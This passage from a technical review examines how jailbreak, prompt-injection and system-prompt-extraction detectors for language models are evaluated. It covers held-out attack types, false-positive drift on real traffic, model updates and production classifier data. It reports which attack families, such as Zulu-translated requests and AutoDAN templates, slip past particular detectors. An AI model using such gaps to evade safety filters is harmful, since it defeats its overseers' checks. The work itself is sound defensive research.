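In some studies, filters perform well on new kinds of attack. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned BERT to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. The model had an AUROC of 0.997 and a TPR of 98.3 percent on random splits. They then removed one type of jailbreak at a time from the training data and tested on that type.

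| Jailbreak type left out | AUROC | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | 0.99 | 96% |
| Posing as a superior model | 1.00 | 100% |
| Invoking an administrator mode | 1.00 | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 0.99 | 96% |
| Ethical appeals | 0.99 | 92% |

The three types with "model" or "mode" in their descriptions are closely related, so removing one leaves similar jailbreaks in the training data. Hawkins and colleagues point out that ethical appeals are the most distinctive type and have the lowest TPR. They labelled a few hundred jailbreaks by type and used classifiers with just over 80 percent accuracy to label the rest, so some jailbreaks of the "unseen" type were probably in the training data under another label.

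A more basic reason these results look so much better than Fomin's is that nearly all the jailbreaks, and all the ordinary prompts listed among the main sources, come from a single collection. The test therefore changes the attacker's strategy but not the source, and any patterns peculiar to that collection help the classifier in both training and testing.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports even better results for AdvGuard, a detector of attempts to extract a system prompt. The paper leaves each of four attack families out of training in turn, and AdvGuard catches 99.98 percent of the unseen attacks on average, with no false positives. All four families have the same narrow goal, which may make them easier to recognise. The benign prompts are split at random between training and test, so the test does not measure false positives on benign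 prompts from a new source.

A filter may also have to apply a new policy. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained image filters that take a written policy as input and decide whether a picture violates it. The correct answer for a picture can depend on the policy, since a medical-education policy might allow nudity that a family policy forbids. The researchers tested the filters on new images under 16 policies from the policy families used in training, and under 12 policies with new definitions.

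| Filter | F1 on familiar policies | F1 on new policies |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8% | 67.0% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.4, not trained for the task | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, not trained for the task | 67.0% | 74.2% |

People judged 90 percent of the cases under the new policies correctly, against 88 percent under the familiar ones, and Gemini also did better on the new policies, so they aren't simply harder. But several other untrained models got worse, so overspecialisation doesn't fully explain the trained filters' drop. Training still helped the 7B filter a great deal, since its base model scored only 12.1 percent on the new policies. A team that had tested only on the familiar policies would have ranked the 7B filter about 20 points above Gemini, but on the new policies it scored 7 points below.

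### Choosing a model on familiar categories

New categories can also change which candidate is best. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) studies safety routers, which read each request and decide which of several language models should answer it. Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model in the pool, and one major benchmark picks that model using the evaluation data. A company couldn't do this, because it has to choose a model before it sees the requests.

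Bhatti and Vaddina measure how much hindsight helps in choosing the safest model. Most of their analysis uses published results from HELM Safety, in which 44 models answered 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They define harm as the share of requests that get a harmful reply, according to either of two language-model judges. For pools of two to 44 models, they choose the safest model on four folds, measure its harm on the fifth, and compare it with the model that looks safest on the evaluation data.

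With random folds, the harm rate of the model chosen in hindsight is 0.001 to 0.018 lower, depending on the size of the pool. With whole categories held out, it is 0.022 to 0.084 lower, or about 2 to 8 fewer harmful replies per 100 requests. These figures follow the benchmark in choosing the hindsight model once, on all the evaluation data. Choosing it separately in each fold gives differences of 0.003 to 0.030 for random folds and 0.045 to 0.113 for held-out categories.

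When the team chooses between two models with random folds, it picks the wrong one in about 6 percent of cases, and the mistake adds 0.04 to harm on average. With categories held out, it picks the wrong one in 21 percent of cases, and the mistake adds 0.20 on average.

Bhatti and Vaddina prove that the expected advantage of hindsight is exactly the sum of selection optimism and regret. Regret is the extra harm from choosing a model that really is worse on the new requests. A separate scoring set removes the optimism from the reported result, but it can't remove the regret, because the team had no examples of the new category when it chose the model.

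The size of the effect varies widely. The next table gives the advantage of hindsight for pools of two models on seven sets of results, with the hindsight model chosen in each fold.

| Results | Random folds | Groups held out |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's HarmBench requests | 0.0026 | 0.0454 |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.0036 | 0.0076 |
| HELM's Simple Safety Tests | 0.0074 | 0.0064 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.0002 | 0.0053 |
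| HELM's version of XSTest | 0.0022 | 0.0044 |
| HarmBench with 16 attack methods | 0.0006 | 0.0019 |
| XSTest with human labels | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

Only three of the seven, HELM's HarmBench requests, SORRY-Bench and AIR-Bench, passed the test that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance. They had predicted an advantage of at least 0.02 for AIR-Bench but found 0.005. On LLMRouterBench, the benchmark whose practice they criticise, choosing with hindsight gave no advantage in the full pool of 20 models, even with whole datasets held out. Hindsight makes no difference when the same model is the best choice with or without the held-out dataset.

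The large HELM result also depends on the copyright category, which supplies 100 of the 393 requests. Without it, the extra advantage from holding out categories falls from about 0.041 to 0.011. In the full pool, the advantage also depends on the judge. It is 0.113 when either judge can mark a reply as harmful, but 0.012 with the GPT judge alone. There is fairly good evidence that new categories can change which model is the better choice, but a loss of several percentage points seems to be the exception.

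The study's router relies on predictions that are closer to those of an ordinary safety filter. It predicts from a request's text whether each model would reply harmfully, then uses these predictions to decide where to send the request. On HELM, the predictions have an AUROC of 0.856 with random folds and 0.651 with categories held out. The router appears to be worth using when tested with random folds, where it causes less harm than even the model chosen in hindsight, but not with categories held out, where it causes more.

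### Are held-out datasets a fair stand-in for real prompts?

One objection to these tests is that a left-out dataset may differ more from the training data than any prompts the filter will receive in use. Mosscap is the only source of password-extraction attacks in Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, so leaving it out removes the whole category from training. The deployed filter would be trained on Mosscap and should do better on such attacks. Some test sets are also difficult by design. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* pairs injected instructions with benign prompts that contain attack-like wording, and real users' benign prompts may contain such wording much less often.

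A company can often train on its own traffic. If next month's prompts come from the same customers doing the same tasks, testing on a held-out part of that traffic may predict performance better than testing on a public dataset left out of training. Bhatti and Vaddina accept this. Their warning doesn't apply when new requests fall into familiar categories, because a classifier that recognises the category is then using legitimate information.

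Held-out datasets can also be easier than real use. Their attacks are fixed, whereas a real attacker can keep rewording a prompt until it gets past the filter. Public datasets often share methods and formats, and Fomin warns that leave-one-dataset-out evaluation will then underestimate the performance loss in deployment. Results on AdvBench and HarmBench show how much training on a similar dataset can help. Benign datasets may also be cleaner than real prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues treat Dolly as curated material and use ToxicChat and WildChat to represent real users' prompts.

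A team can reduce the uncertainty by holding out the datasets that most resemble its expected traffic and reporting the results for each one separately. An email company would learn more from the probe's 17.4 percent FPR on Enron than from an average over 17 sources. A team could also monitor for prompts that look unlike any source in its training data. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tests such a monitor on eleven held-out attack methods and finds that those closest to a known source are the hardest to identify as new. The monitor would therefore be least reliable for attacks that resemble familiar ones, which a filter can also miss, as the HarmBench results show.

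## Does a threshold set on held-out prompts keep its false-positive rate in use?

A filter can rank new prompts almost as well as familiar ones and still raise far more false alarms than planned, because a shift in the scores changes how many harmless prompts cross the fixed threshold. The realised FPR is the false-positive rate that a fixed threshold produces on prompts that weren't used to set it. If the new prompts come from the same source, this rate should stay near the target, apart from the small excess calculated earlier. It can change a lot if they come from a different source, or if a developer updates the language model whose activations the filter uses.

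### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues, whose tests of MTK on near-duplicate attacks appear above, also measured how thresholds perform on real users' prompts, using five detectors on four language models. Four of the detectors use a model's internal signals. MTK, a linear probe and HiddenDetect use activations, which HiddenDetect checks for signs of refusal. GradSafe uses gradients, which show how the model's weights would change if it trained on the prompt. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, checks only for improbable stretches of text.

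For each of the 20 combinations, they set a threshold for a false-positive rate of 5 percent on 200 prompts from Dolly, the curated collection of instructions. They applied it to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of messages that people sent to chatbots. They removed duplicates, and no prompt appeared in both a tuning set and a test set. The table gives the range over the four language models.

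| Detector | Realised FPR on ToxicChat (target 5%) |
|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% |

On WildChat, the false-positive rate exceeded 5 percent for 19 of the 20 combinations, all except HiddenDetect on Mistral, which had a rate of 1.6 percent. But MTK on Llama-2 stayed close to 5 percent on held-out Dolly prompts, so a team that set the threshold on one part of Dolly and tested it on a separate part would have missed the higher rate on WildChat.

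Two hundred prompts are a small tuning set, so some of the excess could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if the tuning and test prompts came from the same source, the realised FPR would exceed about 9 percent only one time in twenty. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded that level. They also reset MTK's threshold on samples of ToxicChat as small as the Dolly set, and the realised FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt matters more here than the number.

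For MTK and the linear probe, false positives rise partly because their reference prompts include 300 other Dolly prompts. The detectors therefore give Dolly prompts unusually low scores, which makes the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. This can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts and still flagged at least 12.2 percent of ToxicChat. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers made little difference, so a few obvious jailbreaks among the supposedly benign prompts don't explain the rise either. However, the remaining benign labels were assigned automatically and may contain errors.

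The difficulty of the benign prompts has a large effect in other tests too. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures the gap between the share of harmful prompts a filter blocks and the share of benign ones, first with ordinary benign prompts and then with deliberately difficult ones. For one text filter, the gap shrinks from 87 points to 22. The harmful prompts stay the same, so the filter's false-positive rate must be 65 points higher on the difficult benign prompts. The increase varies greatly between filters, and for a second text filter it is only 9 points.

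Thresholds set on ToxicChat kept their false-positive rate on WildChat better than thresholds set on Dolly did, and thresholds set on WildChat likewise did better on ToxicChat than Dolly's did. The rate still changed somewhat in both cases. A company without its own traffic would do better to tune its threshold on another service's real prompts than on curated instructions, and should expect to adjust it later.

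### What resetting the threshold costs

Tehabsim and colleagues then set new thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on the separate 500. MTK's realised FPR fell to between 3.2 and 5.4 percent, and detection fell as well. The table shows the effect on the linear probe, with the share of attacks caught averaged over the twelve families.

| Language model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught after resetting |
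|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

With the threshold set on Dolly, the probe on Llama-2 caught 95.4 percent of attacks, but its FPR on real users' prompts was well above 5 percent: it flagged nearly one in five benign ToxicChat prompts. A developer who reported that TPR together with the FPR measured on Dolly would be describing performance that no customer could get. The Dolly threshold was too strict for ToxicChat in only one case, HiddenDetect on Mistral, where resetting it raised detection from 3.7 to 9.4 percent.

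A false-positive limit of 1 percent is closer to what a service with many users could tolerate, but it reduces detection much further. The next table gives the best of the four internal detectors for each language model, with thresholds set on ToxicChat.

| Language model | Best average TPR, 5% budget | Best average TPR, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 70.5% (linear probe) | 36.3% (linear probe) |
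| Llama-3 | 74.2% (MTK) | 41.6% (linear probe) |
| Mistral | 60.8% (MTK) | 28.6% (linear probe) |
| Vicuna | 55.4% (MTK) | 36.9% (MTK) |

Even these figures are slightly optimistic, because the best detector was chosen using the same attacks that score it, which is a form of tuning. MTK on Llama-3 has the highest average AUROC of any combination, 0.962, but catches only 17.4 percent of attacks at the 1 percent budget. A team choosing by AUROC would have picked it over the linear probe, which catches more than twice as many.

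A detector can also miss almost all of an attack family without this showing in its average. At the 5 percent budget, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and language model catch less than a fifth of some family of at least 50 prompts, despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more for that family. Excluding the SAA attacks discussed earlier leaves nine such combinations, usually because they miss harmful requests translated into Zulu. On Llama-2, MTK has an AUROC of 0.902 for the Zulu prompts but catches only 3.4 percent of them. It catches 93.6 percent of AutoDAN, a family of evolved jailbreak templates, on Llama-2 but only 10.8 percent on Mistral. All of these were published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors.

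Tehabsim and colleagues also found possible selection optimism in MTK's released random seeds. The seed determines which reference prompts MTK uses, and the public release fixes one for each language model. When they ran 50 seeds per model and ranked them by average AUROC, the released seed came second for Llama-2 and first for the other three models. They draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds, but four arbitrary seeds would all rank in the top two only about once in 400,000 attempts. Average AUROC varied little between seeds, so the effect on that score is small. The share of a single family that MTK caught varied far more.

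### New templates and formats

A threshold can also fail to keep its false-positive rate after a narrower change than the one from Dolly to ToxicChat. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a filter for email assistants. An injected instruction can spread between assistants if one of them copies it into a reply that another later reads. DonkeyRail is meant to catch this by flagging replies that share a lot of text with the emails the assistant has retrieved. The risk is that it also flags replies that quote an email at the user's request.

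For tuning, Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two language models, Luna and Sol, using 24 request templates with eight source emails each. For testing, Xiao collected another 192 per model, using 24 new templates and source emails in a different format. The tuning rule allowed at most three false alarms per 192 replies, or about 1.6 percent.

| | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on tuning replies | 0 of 192 | 0 of 192 |
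| False alarms on new templates and formats | 15 of 192 (7.8%) | 69 of 192 (35.9%) |

If the tuning replies were independent, the binomial bound would give 95 percent confidence that the true false-positive rate on such replies is below about 1.5 percent. Sampling error alone would then be very unlikely to produce a rate of 7.8 percent, let alone 35.9 percent.

But the replies probably weren't independent, because eight of them shared each template. Xiao's rule places the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, which would normally leave three replies flagged. It left none, so the four highest scores must have been identical, which also suggests dependence. In the extreme case, where all eight replies to each template score alike, the tuning set contains only 24 independent examples, and the upper limit rises to 11.7 percent. Luna's 7.8 percent would fall within that limit, but Sol's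 35.9 percent would still be far above it, so the new templates or formats almost certainly shifted Sol's scores. Xiao changed both at once, so the test can't separate their effects.

In an earlier run, Xiao split the data less carefully, using different emails for tuning and testing but the same three request templates. The tuned threshold raised no false alarms on the test replies. The mix of tasks was somewhat different, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result fits the earlier argument for keeping prompt groups whole.

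At its default threshold of 0.5, DonkeyRail caught 11 of the 19 Luna replies that passed on a working instruction and flagged 36.5 percent of the legitimate test replies. Tuning the threshold for few false alarms reduced its catches to one of the 19. Half of the legitimate tasks required copying text, which must be far rarer in ordinary email, so these rates can't be used to predict how often the filter would interrupt an office worker.

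Xiao also found a mistake in how DonkeyRail's public code calculates error rates. When the requested threshold falls between two points on the ROC curve, the code interpolates between them instead of counting the flagged examples. For one version of the filter, it gives a false-positive rate of 50.0 percent at a threshold of 0.5, while a direct count gives 23 of 1,500, or 1.5 percent. The published false-positive rate was wrong for 19 of 21 versions, usually by less than this.

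### When the model beneath the filter changes

A probe that reads a language model's activations depends on that model staying the same. Shire and Kim trained linear probes on one version of a model, set a threshold for a 1 percent false-positive rate, and then scored the same test prompts on the next version without changing the probe or the threshold. They did this 18 times, covering 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters.

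The FPR at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The table gives five of the tests.

| Update | New FPR ÷ old FPR | TPR before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
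| Llama-3-8B to 3.1, base models | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to 3.1, instruct models | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, instruct models | 1.0 | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, instruct models | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

(Each ratio is an average over 1,000 random divisions of the benign prompts, which is why the first is larger than 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

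This can happen when an update shifts all the scores. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1 percent. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the filter flags 3.4 percent of benign prompts, and if it raises them by a full standard deviation, 9.2 percent. AUROC stays the same because the harmful prompts' scores rise by the same amount. The real updates also changed the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim found that the changes in mean and spread together accounted for the new FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases with preregistered predictions. Among the 22 cases where the rate had really changed, this held in only 17.

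Ten in 18 probably overstates the risk for most companies. Eight of the ten come from the first half of the study, where nearly every update turns a base model into an instruction-tuned one, and few companies would make that change under a filter already in use. The second half includes four ordinary releases of chat models. Two left the FPR roughly unchanged, one doubled it, and one cut it to about a twentieth but also halved detection. In the Llama release that doubled it, the standard system message changed along with the weights, so either could have caused the increase. Four smaller steps late in post-training had almost no effect.

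A model change can raise the FPR much more on one kind of prompt than on another. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the FPR on the study's main test prompts rose by 17 percent, while the probe flagged the safe prompts in XSTest 2.2 times as often as before. Fine-tuning can also raise the FPR quickly. After 25 training steps on a safety dataset, the FPR at the worst-affected layer of Mistral-7B was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Each figure comes from one training run.

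A company can detect the problem without new labels by running its stored benign prompts through the updated model and counting how many are flagged. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer in the first half of the study, this method detected 93.6 percent of the cases where the FPR had doubled or halved, while a check based on a drop in AUROC detected 1.9 percent.

In the nine tests where Shire and Kim report this, resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts returned the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The reset did not always restore detection. For the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B in the table's first row, it lowered TPR from 79.1 percent to 35.1 percent, below the 39.6 percent before the update. Most of the apparent improvement after the update had come from flagging more prompts of every kind. Checking for this requires labelled harmful prompts,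 which a company needs to keep alongside the benign ones. The stored benign prompts must also resemble current traffic, since a reset on Dolly would restore the target rate only on Dolly.

A filter that reads text with its own weights has this weakness when the vendor upgrades the filter, but not when a company updates the guarded chatbot, although that update may change the replies the filter sees.

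### What developers report from production

Few developers publish how often their filters fire on live traffic. Anthropic has done so for several systems that guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first systems, which use classifiers trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes their successors.

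| System | Limit used to set the threshold | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Robustness took priority | about 44% |
| 2025, improved version | Not stated for this version | about 1.74% |
| 2025, chemical weapons only | At most 0.5 points more refusals on WildChat conversations | 0.38 points more |
| 2026, retrained copy of the earlier design | 0.1% on WildChat | 0.073% |
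| 2026, one classifier reads prompt and reply together | 0.1% on WildChat | 0.038% |
| 2026, cheap classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 0.1% on WildChat for the larger classifier alone | 0.036% |
| 2026, final system with a linear probe first | Not stated for this system | 0.050% |

Where the table gives both a limit and a production rate, the production rate is lower. Tehabsim and colleagues saw the opposite when they moved from Dolly to ToxicChat. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic tuned on WildChat, a dataset of real users' conversations. The filter's narrow subject may also help, because most people never ask a chatbot about anything close to nerve agents. But according to the 2025 paper, the increase in false positives is more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher could see many more refusals than the average user.

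Nobody has labelled the refused queries, and some were presumably harmful, so these refusal rates aren't quite false-positive rates. If nearly all traffic is benign, the refusal rate is close to an upper limit on the false-positive rate, which could be much lower.

The 0.38-point increase is also based on a small count, 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's web summary of the paper, describes the increase as not statistically significant. But if the classifiers caused all 19 refusals and removed none, a 95 percent interval for the added rate would run from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent, which excludes zero.

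Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the new system has a "much lower refusal rate" than the old one, and Cunningham and colleagues compare its rate of 0.05 percent with the old system's 0.38 percent. Much of that difference may come from a stricter threshold. When they retrained the earlier design and set it to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat, it refused 0.073 percent of production traffic. The new system's rate is about a third lower than that, and the two intermediate designs had even lower rates than the new system. The stronger arguments for the new system are its compute use, which is about a thirtieth of the retrained design's, and its resistance to attack.

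Benchmark false-positive rates are usually far higher than these. Fomin's probe, for example, had a rate of 17.4 percent on the Enron emails. The comparison gives little evidence about which filter is better, because the subjects, thresholds and prompts differ, but it does show how widely the accepted false-positive rates vary. A filter that flags 1 percent of benign prompts would stop 10,000 in every million, and one that flags 0.05 percent would stop 500. A test set of 500 benign prompts, like those used for ToxicChat and WildChat, is too small to show whether a filter meets the lower rate, since even 3,000 prompts without a false alarm only support an upper limit of 0.1 percent.

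The 2026 paper partly separates tuning from scoring. Its roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts come only from testers whose attempts Anthropic never used in training, so one person's variations all fall on the same side of the split. But when Cunningham and colleagues combined two classifiers, they chose the weighting that let the fewest attacks through on the test set. They found that equal weights worked nearly as well for the best pair, so the gain from this choice is probably small. They also had human testers attack the finished system.

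### Why missed attacks rarely get a label

Production traffic gives much better information about false alarms than about misses. A wrongly blocked user may complain, and a reviewer can read the flagged prompts. A harmful prompt that gets through looks like other unflagged traffic until somebody reads it or discovers its consequences.

Random checks of unflagged prompts find very few of the harmful ones. In the opening example, 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and the filter misses 20 of them, leaving 20 harmful prompts among 97,922 unflagged ones. A reviewer who reads 5,000 of the unflagged prompts at random will find about one miss. Reading more of the prompts that score just below the threshold finds more misses per hour, but it doesn't show how many harmful prompts score near zero, and these may be the ones the filter has never learned to recognise.

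Developers therefore measure detection with attacks they commission. Anthropic's testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one jailbreak that drew detailed answers to most of the target questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but it doesn't give a true-positive rate for real traffic, because real attackers send a different mix of attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that adversaries typically develop new attacks to get around defences that used to work.

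### Running a filter without acting on it

A company can measure false alarms on its own traffic before they affect users by running a shadow deployment, in which the filter scores live prompts and the software records its decisions but blocks nothing. Anthropic ran its final system this way from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 to obtain the 0.05 percent figure. The trial also showed that the probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier. This share determines much of the running cost.

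The recorded prompts can serve as a local tuning set, and setting a threshold on them takes little labelling. Suppose a company records 100,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and wants a false-positive rate of at most 0.1 percent. That allows 99 false alarms. Reviewers label prompts from the highest score down until they reach the hundredth benign one, and set the threshold at its score. Since only 100 prompts are harmful, they read at most 200. The prompts with lower scores don't affect the threshold, so they need no labels.

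The next few weeks of traffic can then be the scoring set. The company applies the fixed threshold, reviews the flagged messages, and compares the false alarms with the budget. Unlike shuffling the whole period into folds, splitting by date tests the threshold on later traffic, as in real use. Repeated messages from one customer should still stay on one side of the split.

Flagging the top-scoring 0.1 percent of all traffic requires no labels, but it works only while the share of harmful prompts stays steady. A wave of attacks would raise that share and make the filter more permissive. Shire and Kim tested a similar method after model updates, keeping the threshold at the same rank among unlabelled prompts. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1 to 5 percent, they took up most of the top ranks and pushed the threshold up. The FPR dropped to between 12 and 31 percent of its target,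 and on most of the tests the filter caught little more than a fifth of harmful prompts.

A silent run can also expose a mistake that no benchmark contains. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an AI agent's output for quality problems rather than harm. It had raised no false alarms on four benign test cases, but on its first day with live data, a rule against repeated boilerplate fired on star ratings, which about ten content sources legitimately shared. The false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers corrected the rule that day, and the monitor then ran silently for 26 days without firing. Even if the days were independent, that record only supports an upper limit of about 11 percent on the daily chance of a false alarm. Because the monitor raised no flags, the record also doesn't show whether it would catch a real fault.
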